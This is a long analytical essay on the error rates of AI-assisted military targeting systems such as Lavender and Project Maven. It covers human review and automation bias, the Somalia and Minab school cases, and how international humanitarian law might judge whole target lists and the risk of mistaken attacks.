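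The IDF denies applying such limits by category. It told the Guardian that its procedures require an assessment of the expected advantage and civilian harm for each target, and it rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in some cases but that no one could fix a number for a whole category of targets.

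If the officers' account is accurate, planners also lacked a reliable count of bystanders. B. said that at first they didn't really count the people in each house, because they couldn't tell who was at home. A planner who wanted to include misidentification in the proportionality judgment would have had an uncertain error rate and an even less certain estimate of how many other people would die.

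### What would settle the question

The most useful step would be a blind re-check. Analysts would receive names drawn at random from several score ranges, including below the threshold, without the scores. Two analysts would separately assess each person, applying a written legal test and drawing on some information the classifier had not used. If they often disagreed, their answers could not be used to measure the classifier's error rate.

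The analysts would also need to be able to answer "unknown". Suppose they confirm 240 of 300 names as lawful targets, reject 30 and cannot decide about the other 30. The false discovery rate is then between 10% and 20%. Leaving out the undecided cases would give 11%, which looks more precise but assumes that the error rate is the same among the undecided cases as among the decided ones.

Recall would still be hard to measure this way. If Lavender missed about 14,000 of 47,653 fighters, the missed fighters would make up 0.6% of the more than two million people below the threshold, and a random sample of 1,000 of those people would include about six of them. The legal judgment about a list depends more on the people wrongly named on it, who are much easier to sample.

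The classified list of 47,653 names allows another test. The army could count how many of the people Lavender marked in October 2023 also appear in the groups' own documents. It would have to leave out anyone it had added to the classified list because of Lavender, or the test would partly compare Lavender with itself. A payroll would also include people with no fighting role, and an old document might omit a fighter.

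Investigations after strikes could catch the later mistakes, such as borrowed phones and absent targets, but to estimate how often they happen, a force has to choose at random which strikes to investigate. The IDF says it investigates "exceptional incidents", which may uncover serious failures but cannot give a rate. If investigators look at 50 of 1,000 strikes because of complaints and find 30 mistakes, the true error rate could be 3% or many times that. The random sample need not be large. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*), and 300 investigations would cover 2% of them. Investigators would still struggle to reach the sites and establish who had died while the fighting continued.

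The overall share of civilians among the dead can't replace such investigations, because it doesn't measure how often the army chose the wrong target. The database report gives a share of at least 83%. Even with a perfect classifier, the share would be about 83% if each strike killed one fighter and five bystanders. A high share may still be strong evidence of harm to civilians.

Israel is not alone in lacking this kind of feedback, at least in public. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2025) cites criticism by the research organisation RAND that the American military lacked the structures to monitor trends in civilian harm over time. The American programme for reducing and responding to such harm was meant to help, but Lawfare describes it as unravelling, a decline that began before the Trump administration.

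Outsiders would also have to see the results, because a force has an interest in reporting a low rate. An independent body could examine them in confidence. It would need the sample size, the legal test, every change to the threshold and the number of listed people whom the force attacked. None of this requires publishing the features that fighters could use to avoid detection. The IDF could also disclose how many people its analysts investigated and rejected after Lavender flagged them. If analysts examined each person independently, as the IDF says, its records should contain that number.

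## Whether human review removes the errors: the evidence from Project Maven and Iran

Knowing how many people analysts rejected would be useful because defenders of these systems say that critics look at the wrong figure. They regard a classifier's list as a draft, and say the error rate that matters is the one left after people have reviewed it. They also say this rate should be compared with the rate of mistakes people make when they choose targets unaided. If reviewers catch most of the wrong names, and unaided analysts would have chosen more wrong names than remain, a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time could still make war safer for civilians.

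### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a classifier proposes 10,000 names, of which 1,000 are wrong. Reviewers reject half of the wrong names, but also 5% of the 9,000 right ones. They approve 8,550 right names and 500 wrong ones, so about 5.5% of the 9,050 approved names are wrong.

Review multiplies the ratio of wrong names to right ones by the share of wrong names that reviewers approve, divided by the share of right names they approve. Here that is 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. A reviewer who rejects half of all names at random leaves the ratio unchanged. An armed force that reports only how many names its analysts rejected has therefore not shown that the review works. It also has to show that the rejected names were mostly wrong.

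A second reviewer as good as the first would bring the wrong share down to 3% if their mistakes were unrelated. But their mistakes will often be related, because a phone that has changed hands misleads an analyst who opens the same records as the program. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 wrong names come from faulty data of this kind, and no reviewer can detect these errors from the same data. The other 400 come from the program misjudging good data, and each reviewer catches 80% of those.

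| Review | Wrong names approved | Right names approved | Wrong share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| One reviewer who catches half of all errors | 500 | 8,550 | 5.5% |
| Two such reviewers, with unrelated mistakes | 250 | 8,123 | 3.0% |
| One reviewer who relies on the program's data | 680 | 8,550 | 7.4% |
| Two such reviewers | 616 | 8,123 | 7.0% |
| Ten such reviewers | 600 | 5,389 | 10.0% |

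A long chain of approval can look rigorous but achieve very little. After ten reviewers, the share of wrong names on the list is as high as it was at the start, because none of them can catch the 600 errors and each rejects 5% of the correct names that remain.

Checking names against a different source removes more errors. If an observer on the ground checks the list after the first of these reviewers and catches half of the remaining errors, the wrong names fall from 680 to 340, or about 4% of the list. Such checks are slow. Reviewing 10,000 names takes 56 hours of work at the 20 seconds per name reported for Lavender, but 5,000 hours at half an hour per name.

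### How far people defer to automated advice

The catch rates in the table are invented. Real ones may be lower because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions, which psychologists call automation bias.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments closest to targeting. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say which of the two an unmarked image showed and whether to attack. A robot then gave an opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

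Suppose analysts working alone would correctly doubt 80% of the wrong names, but drop 60% of those objections because the program disagrees. They would catch only 32% of the errors and miss 680 of the 1,000 wrong names. The reviewer who relied on the program's data missed just as many, although these analysts had good data of their own.

The participants were not soldiers, and they had only a fleeting memory to check the robot's assessment against. A trial with doctors suggests that wrong advice can also mislead professionals who have a file in front of them, though they may resist it better. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. For half of the doctors, the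 researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, against 85% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

The design of the review also affects whether people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people a labelling task with AI suggestions. Requiring participants to correct the errors they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An army could expect the same effect if it made analysts justify every rejection in writing, but not every approval.

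Errors may also be harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If reviewers of target lists behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of a classifier's remaining errors as it improves. The reviewed list would still get better, but by less than the classifier did.

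People can also trust software too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and gave them advice. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge deferred too readily, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. Deference does no harm in itself when the program is right more often than the reviewer, but reviewers are there to catch the cases in which it is wrong.

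### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

Project Maven is the Pentagon's program for finding targets in drone footage, satellite images and other data. It has two main parts, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept. Computer vision detects objects such as vehicles in images. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support software, brings many streams of data together on one screen. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about its involvement.

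The public accuracy figures for Maven concern computer vision. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The journalist Katrina Manson found that the first models were less accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures from her book on the program, which are below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times below 10%.

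These numbers are a poor guide to civilian harm, because "accuracy" here could mean several of the measures in the table of errors. If it means recall, the program missed 40 of every 100 tanks and the analysts missed 16. Missing a tank is a military failing, but it doesn't kill a civilian. The lawyer needs to know how often the program labels a farmer's lorry a military vehicle, and that rate could be almost anything when recall is 60%. The figures are also several years old, and computer vision has improved a great deal since.

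They also cannot show how people and software perform together, which depends on how the force combines them. Suppose the analysts find 84% of tanks and wrongly flag 2% of civilian vehicles, the program finds 60% and wrongly flags 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the force pursues anything that either of them flags, it finds about 94% of the tanks but also pursues nearly 7% of the civilian vehicles. If it pursues only what both flag, it finds 50% of the tanks and pursues 0.1% of the civilian vehicles. Defenders of human review have the second arrangement in mind, but armed forces often buy software for the first, because the software finds what people miss.

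### Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home after the three had finished work at an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports, citing Manson's book, that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

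The strike killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm. The American military rejected his claim that he was a civilian victim. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a test would have recorded no mistake. The error came when a person, within moments and in the middle of a raid, judged the vehicle to be a threat. Human judgment therefore introduced an error instead of filtering one out. The correct detection made that error possible, since the men in the car would have been spared if an observer had overlooked the car.

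### Somalia before and after December 2017

Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Airwars compared the alleged American strikes it had recorded in the two years before with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts in the first two rows below and the shares in the last row. The third row is calculated from the first two.

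| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least × 1.4 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 come from a higher number of deaths per strike.

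It isn't certain that the strikes became more dangerous for civilians. One strike in seven is about nine of the 64, and a little over one in five is about 32 of the 153. Those shares differ by about seven percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about eleven, so chance alone could explain the difference.

The underlying reports also vary in quality. Airwars' earlier page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only reports that Airwars rated as fair or that American forces had confirmed. American forces had confirmed five deaths over that period. The two figures in the newer comparison add up to 104 for just four years, so they presumably include weaker reports.

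A more serious problem is that Maven and looser rules for strikes in Somalia both date from 2017. That March, President Trump declared Somalia an area of active hostilities. As Brian Castner explained to Democracy Now!, this replaced the Obama administration's requirement of near certainty before a strike with the rules that applied in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes. The American general Thomas Waldhauser said the looser rules allowed the military "to prosecute targets in a more rapid fashion". In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, someone who took part in the strikes said that there was "almost no quality control" in vetting them, and that Africa required fewer checks than Afghanistan had.

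The timing fits the looser rules better than the software as an explanation. According to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, which preserves reporting by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the United States launched at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the number of the year before. Maven reached Somalia about a month before that year ended, so most of the rise across the two countries came before Maven did. The before-and-after comparison also counts nine months under the looser rules as part of the "before" period, which raises the earlier figures and hides part of the effect of changing the rules.

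The counts therefore can't show that Maven caused the additional deaths. They are consistent with Maven having contributed, since the program was meant to find more targets more quickly, and looser rules made strikes on those targets easier to approve. The counts also don't support the claim that AI made targeting more precise, because a force that had become much more precise should have killed fewer civilians per strike. Palantir nevertheless told the two outlets that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Intercept names the other causes and considers it nearly impossible to isolate the role of AI, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

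### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's figure of 156, while Iranian state media reported 168.

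The United States has not directly accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the American command for the region, testified in May that the inquiry "correlated" the event with an American missile. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. The Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

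If the mission is right about the point of impact, the attackers aimed at the children's school because they had misidentified it, most likely from old data. Satellite images described in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* show that the building was part of the Guard's compound in 2013. By 2016, a fence separated the two, and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

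The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but that the note went no further because the systems involved were not connected. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

### Whether AI played a part

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) was the first detailed account. Its sources, former officers and others familiar with the campaign, said the compound was probably on a target list that American forces had built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and human reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this one. Albergotti thought AI unlikely to make such an error, since an internet search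 could have found the school.

Bloomberg later reported a larger role for software. People involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the Maven Smart System then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose numbers had been cut, did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the attack, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision.

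Some early attention went to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used within Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. No public evidence shows that Claude had any part in choosing the school. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so all of this rests on unnamed sources.

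The two main accounts are more compatible than the headlines make them seem. People let the record go out of date, the software passed it on as a recommendation, and people approved the recommendation. This is the shared-data case in the table, because the decades-old list, the lawyers, the program and the final reviewers apparently all relied on the same entry. The people involved were also busy. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and cites former officials who said that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up.

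### Why a test would have missed it

Developers would measure Maven's error rate for buildings by checking its recommendations against reference labels, and for most buildings in Iran the only labels available to them were the entries in the military's own database. Such a test would count recommending the school as correct because the recommendation matched the database.

Suppose the database lists 5,000 sites as military, and 50 of them have since become schools, clinics or shops. A program that reproduces the database perfectly has a measured precision of 100% but a real precision of 99%. Improving the program cannot reduce the number of wrong sites, because the errors were already in the data. Even knowing the real rate would not have alerted anyone to Minab, because a disused warehouse and a full classroom each count as one error, and a commander who learned that 1% of the sites were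 out of date would still not know which ones.

Checking a recent image would have helped. Such images existed, and the fence was nearly ten years old. The building was on a standing list, so striking it was less urgent than striking a rocket crew about to fire. If the reviewers had even a day, the check was almost certainly feasible, and on Wolf's view of precautions, failing to do it matters much more than any percentage.

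The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes the military has since made to Maven, which let the software reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Maven can therefore check human records, which supports Albergotti's point, but it still cannot correct an outdated entry in the official database by itself.

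Base rates affect this check too. If the software flags 90% of the 50 outdated sites and 10% of the 4,950 current ones, it raises 540 flags, of which 45 are correct. Analysts who find that 11 of every 12 flags are false may start to dismiss them. Still, properly investigating 540 sites is far easier than investigating 5,000, and the software would miss only five outdated sites.

### How often people err without a classifier

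On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bomb attack for the Islamic State. They fired a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the supposed explosives were probably water containers. An air force review found no violation of the law. It attributed the strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, and noted that video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch. No public account reports that a classifier helped choose the car.

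The observers had eight hours rather than 20 seconds, but the extra time did not help because they kept interpreting what they saw to fit what they already believed. More review time helps only if reviewers use it to look for evidence that the target has been misidentified.

One case can't establish an error rate. The closest estimate comes from *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal's investigation of air strikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq. One in five of the 103 strikes they sampled had killed civilians. In about half of those, or roughly ten strikes, they could find no Islamic State target nearby, and many seemed to rest on poor or outdated intelligence. That is about 10% of the sample, with a likely range of about 5% to 17%. All of these strikes took place before Maven reached Iraq in December 2017.

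Ten percent is also the error rate reported for Lavender's list, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. Khan and Gopal counted strikes that had passed every stage of human approval, while the Lavender figure comes from before the final review. They could also count only mistakes that killed someone, so their figure leaves out a bomb on an empty house that had never been a military site. The comparison does show that a commander who rejects a classifier for being wrong one time in ten can't assume that the older method was better.

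Armies detect less misidentification than outside investigators do. For *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), Khan analysed more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties. Those documents listed misidentification as a factor in 4% of cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the footnote on collateral damage, put the share above half. These figures cover only cases in which civilians were harmed, so they don't give the probability that the next strike will hit the wrong person.

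### What would settle the question

The best evidence would come from a trial in which people alone, software alone, and people with software judge the same cases. The cases could come from a past war in which captured documents or investigations on the ground later established who was a fighter and what each building was. Some cases should contain the faults that matter in practice, such as phones that had changed hands and outdated database entries. The researchers would count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

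The trial needs all three groups because people working with software do not reliably outperform the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better one alone. It tended to do better when people outperformed the software and worse when the software outperformed people. On the old Maven figures, 84% for people and 60% for the software, human review should therefore help. It might not help with a newer, more accurate classifier, unless the reviewers have information the classifier lacks.

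Even a fairly small trial of this kind, with about 550 approved names in each group, would have an 80% chance of telling a wrong share of 10% from one of 5.5%. Researchers should also vary the conditions, so that some analysts get 20 seconds and others an hour, some record their own judgment before seeing the score, and some have a source that the program had not used. If the extra source made a difference but the extra time did not, a force would know to give analysts more sources rather than more time.

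Armed forces could also test their reviewers on the job. Airports insert fictitious images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. An army could similarly add files it knows to be wrong to its analysts' queue, with a safeguard that removes every one before it reaches a commander. The defence of human review depends on the share of wrong files that analysts catch, and no armed force has published that figure.

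To measure how new software affects civilians, a force could give it to its units in random order, keep the strike rules the same, and compare the units that have it with those still waiting. If the Pentagon had introduced Maven this way in 2017 and recorded which strikes used it, Airwars would not have had to infer Maven's effect from two totals.

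## Whether to judge each attack or the whole target list

Most of the additional civilian deaths that Airwars counted in Somalia came from the larger number of strikes. Misidentifications increase in the same way, so a force that attacks ten times as many targets at the same error rate makes ten times as many mistakes. Lawyers who judge each attack separately may find nothing wrong with any of them, even though judging the whole list would show many foreseeable civilian deaths.

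### How small risks add up

Suppose a force has 1,000 people on its list, and the evidence gives each of them a 95% chance of being a lawful target. A reasonable commander might be certain enough to attack any one of them. If the force attacks all 1,000, it should expect about 50 mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated, the number will probably be between 37 and 63, and the chance of making none is about one in 20 billion trillion.

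| Attacks | Expected mistakes at 95% | Chance of none | Expected mistakes at 99% | Chance of none |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50 | practically 0 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 500 | practically 0 | 100 | practically 0 |

A force that improves its precision from 95% to 99% and then carries out 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000 makes twice as many mistakes.

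The expected number of mistakes is the same whether or not the mistakes are related, but the chance of making none can be very different. Suppose all 1,000 names come from one source, and there is a 5% chance that the source invented them all. Each name is still 95% likely to be right, and the expected number of mistakes is still 50, but the force has a 95% chance of making none and a 5% chance of making 1,000. Real lists fall between this case and one where mistakes are independent, because a fault in the phone data affects many names but not all.

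The commander with 100 names, by contrast, can expect about ten of them to be wrong, based on checks of earlier lists. If exactly ten are wrong, attacking all 100 people guarantees ten mistakes. Even if the commander attacks only 20 of them, chosen at random, the chance of making no mistakes is under 10%.

### The case for judging each attack

The Protocol's wording favours judging attacks one at a time. Both articles on proportionality refer to "an attack", and the duty to verify binds those who plan or decide upon an attack. Article 49(1), as the Guide to Humanitarian Law paraphrases it, defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary. Putting a name on a target list is not an act of violence, and it kills no one unless the commander then decides to strike.

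Commanders also decide with particular facts in front of them. *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects and Criminal Accountability* argues that compliance depends on the judgment of the person who decided to launch the attack, in the circumstances at the time. An ICRC report on an expert meeting starts from a similar question, whether the harm from a particular attack was lawful.

A rule based only on totals would treat careful forces unfairly. A force that carries out 10,000 attacks at 99% certainty makes about 100 mistakes, while one that carries out 100 attacks at 60% certainty makes about 40. The rule would judge the first force more harshly because it kills more people by mistake, even though the second is far more careless. It would also be strange if a commander who ordered one attack on good evidence broke the law because colleagues had ordered 999 others on equally good evidence.

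Outsiders who see only the total may be unable to tell which kind of force they are judging. Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* (2025), points out that civilian casualties alone don't prove that an attacker targeted civilians or attacked indiscriminately. Nasu also warns that commanders and outside reviewers increasingly apply the law differently, which weakens soldiers' confidence in it.

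Supporters of judging each attack separately can add that this approach can still account for the total. If a planner counts an expected 0.05 wrongful deaths in each of 1,000 proportionality judgments, the planner has counted all 50 expected deaths.

### The case for judging the list

However, if planners count only harm that is more likely than not, the 5% chance of killing a wrongly listed person counts as zero in every attack. A thousand separate judgments then leave out all 50 expected deaths, although the planners can be practically certain that many of them will happen. The case for judging the whole list therefore gets stronger the more lawyers round small risks down to zero.

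The choice also affects which precautions are feasible. Suppose two weeks of work on the classifier would reduce the share of wrong names from 5% to 4%. Few commanders would delay a single urgent attack by two weeks to lower the risk of a mistake by one percentage point. But on a list of 1,000 names, the same work would spare about ten people from being attacked by mistake. Only someone responsible for the whole list can weigh the delay against those ten lives.

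The officer who sets the threshold is in this position. In the hypothetical territory with 20,000 fighters, about 60% of the names added by moving from the strict threshold to the middle one were wrong. A commander who later considers one of those names may know only the error rate for the whole list, and a review of a single attack would not examine the decision to add the whole group of names.

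It is less clear whether this officer "plans or decides upon an attack" within the meaning of Article 57. Setting the threshold looks like planning if forces routinely attack people because they are on the list, as the Israeli officers described. It looks more like deciding where analysts should search if every name only starts an independent investigation, as the IDF says.

The duty of constant care avoids this difficulty because it covers "military operations", a wider term than "attacks". In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, Dorsey treats constant care and precautions as duties that apply before and during a commander's proportionality assessment. A force could therefore owe civilians care when it sets a classifier's threshold, even if nobody has yet planned an attack. This argument is weaker for states that are not party to Additional Protocol I, because the duty of constant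 care may not bind them.

### Adding up harm and advantage

Some states look beyond the individual strike when they measure military advantage. When Britain, Germany and several other states ratified the Protocol, they declared that the advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) also refers to "overall" advantage. If a state counts the combined advantage of one night's strikes on 100 people, it should also count the combined mistakes it expects from them. This reading could allow a coordinated operation to be treated as one attack, but applying it to every strike from the same list over several months would be hard to justify.

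In the Kupreškić case in 2000, judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal suggested that repeated attacks, each in a grey area between lawful and unlawful, might together break the law. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia replied that individually lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them. The two positions are compatible if the attacks in the grey area were never clearly lawful, and an attack on someone with a 10% or 20% chance of being a civilian may be in that area.

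Adding up harm and advantage across the whole list matters most when either does not grow in proportion to the number of attacks. Mistakenly killing one of a district's 20 doctors is terrible for that doctor's family and patients, but killing all 20 also leaves the district without medical care. Military advantage can also grow faster than the number of attacks. An armed group may easily replace one junior fighter but collapse if it loses 800 in a week, so judging the whole list can make attacks easier to justify.

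Diamond and van Benthem also examine the mental harm that builds up when civilians live through repeated attacks. They ask how far three existing rules cover it: civilians' general protection from the dangers of military operations, constant care, and proportionality. In their view, parties to a conflict must set up a framework for applying these protections. A target list approved in advance would be a natural place to apply such a framework, because planners know roughly how many attacks will follow and where.

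Scholars have also proposed a rule of "strategic proportionality". It would require states to weigh cumulative civilian harm against their strategic objectives, in addition to judging each attack. Judging each attack would remain essential because, if commanders could choose the larger calculation instead, they might weigh hundreds of mistaken killings against the advantage of winning the war, and almost nothing would look excessive.

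### How often a method must be wrong to be indiscriminate

Article 51(4) offers a more direct way to judge the list because it prohibits methods of combat that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Wolf thinks an extremely high error rate could make the use of a classifier indiscriminate, but gives no figure. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether an autonomous weapon would be indiscriminate at an error rate of 50% or 70%, but leaves the question open because states have not agreed on how much error is tolerable.

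The traditional rule against indiscriminate attacks is narrower than the everyday word suggests. Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future*, explains that it covers weapons nobody can aim, such as bombs carried by balloons, and weapons whose effects nobody can control, such as biological ones. It also covers attacks the attacker did not aim. Few weapons are indiscriminate everywhere, since even a crude one could lawfully be used against a barracks in an empty desert.

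Townley distinguishes two ways of hitting a civilian building by mistake. A force might use a precise weapon but rely on faulty information that it should have checked, or it might drop an unguided bomb from high altitude and miss. Townley calls the first attack indiscriminate only in a loose sense, because the force was reckless about what it was attacking. A classifier's mistakes are of the first kind, since the missile hits the man the crew aimed at.

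The UN fact-finding mission on Iran, whose conclusions do not bind courts, apparently did not consider that distinction decisive. It found reasonable grounds to call the strike on the Minab school indiscriminate, even though it thought the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at.

International judges have mostly dealt with inaccurate weapons. In May 1995 Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb. His forces fired unguided Orkan rockets from close to their maximum range of 50 kilometres. At that range, a rocket could miss by about 1,000 metres. Each rocket scattered bomblets over about two hectares. If it was equally likely to land anywhere within 1,000 metres of the aiming point, it had less than a 1% chance of covering a particular building. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2007 that the rockets could not hit specific targets at that range, and that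 it therefore did not matter whether Zagreb contained military objectives.

The trial judges in the Gotovina case tried to set a more exact standard by treating shells that landed more than 200 metres from a lawful target as unlawful attacks. According to Townley, 4.5% of the attacks failed this test, and the judges inferred criminal intent from that share. The appeals judges found in 2012 that the trial judges had not justified the 200-metre limit, and overturned the convictions by three votes to two.

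Neither case established a maximum error rate, and together they leave a wide range of rates unresolved. A weapon that would miss a given building more than 99 times in 100 was indiscriminate, while the 4.5% figure could not support a conviction because it rested on an unexplained limit. Both cases also concerned where munitions landed rather than whom the attackers had selected.

Martić is still a useful comparison because the finding depended on the range from which his forces fired. A classifier's precision similarly depends on where a force uses it. In the earlier examples, the same classifier got under 5% of the names on its list wrong in one district, but 86% wrong in a territory with only 2,000 fighters. A court could find that attacking everyone on the territory's list was indiscriminate without ruling against the classifier's use everywhere.

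The answer also depends on the comparison a court chooses. Random selection in the territory with 2,000 fighters would be wrong 99.8% of the time. A list with 86% wrong names is much better than chance, so it isn't indiscriminate if that means choosing blindly. But under Article 51(4), a force must be able to direct the method at military objectives, and it can't do that in any useful sense with a method that selects six civilians for every fighter. A 50% limit would at least rule out methods that are wrong more often than right, though nothing in the treaty shows that a 49% error rate would be acceptable.

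### Whether knowing the rate makes a mistake a crime

Not every breach of these rules is a war crime. Under Article 85(3) of the Protocol, making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, "wilfully" covers recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen without being certain of it, but not negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this reading in the Galić case.

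A commander who knows that ten of 100 names are wrong, and attacks all 100 people, accepts that some of them are civilians. But every soldier who attacks despite some doubt accepts a similar possibility, and the law permits many such attacks. Recklessness must therefore mean taking an unjustified risk. The error rate can prove that the commander knew of the risk, while the rules on distinction and precautions determine whether taking it was justified. Recklessness would be much easier to establish against an officer who knows that most of the people added by lowering the classifier's threshold are not lawful targets, and orders attacks on all of them without further checks, than against one who attacks a carefully investigated person at 90% certainty.

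The ICC's statute is stricter. It makes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians a crime, and in the 2008 Katanga case the court's judges required direct intent, meaning that the attacker must want to attack civilians. A commander who hopes and believes that the target is a fighter does not have this intent, even after seeing that the classifier has a 10% error rate.

The statute's general rule on intent also covers people who know that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which judges have interpreted as near certainty. Whether judges apply that test to each attack or to the whole list could decide the case. An officer who approves 1,000 attacks, each at 95% certainty, can be nearly certain that together they will kill a civilian, even though no single attack is nearly certain to do so.

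The total is better evidence of recklessness than of intent. If this argument relies only on the total, it also implies that an officer who approved 10,000 attacks at 99.9% certainty intended to kill civilians, because the officer would be nearly certain that some of the attacks would do so. A government that builds a long tunnel may be almost certain that a worker will die, but that does not mean it intends to kill anyone. The ICC crime also concerns attacks directed at civilians, not a set of attacks that will predictably include some mistakes.

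In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), Bo considers whether the ICC crime could include risk-taking, such as dolus eventualis, in which someone foresees a possible result and accepts it. Bo argues that this standard would better capture the wrong of knowingly accepting the risk of killing civilians in an AI-supported attack. But even this lower standard would fail in most cases where people and machines work together, because the technology changes what the people perceive and understand.

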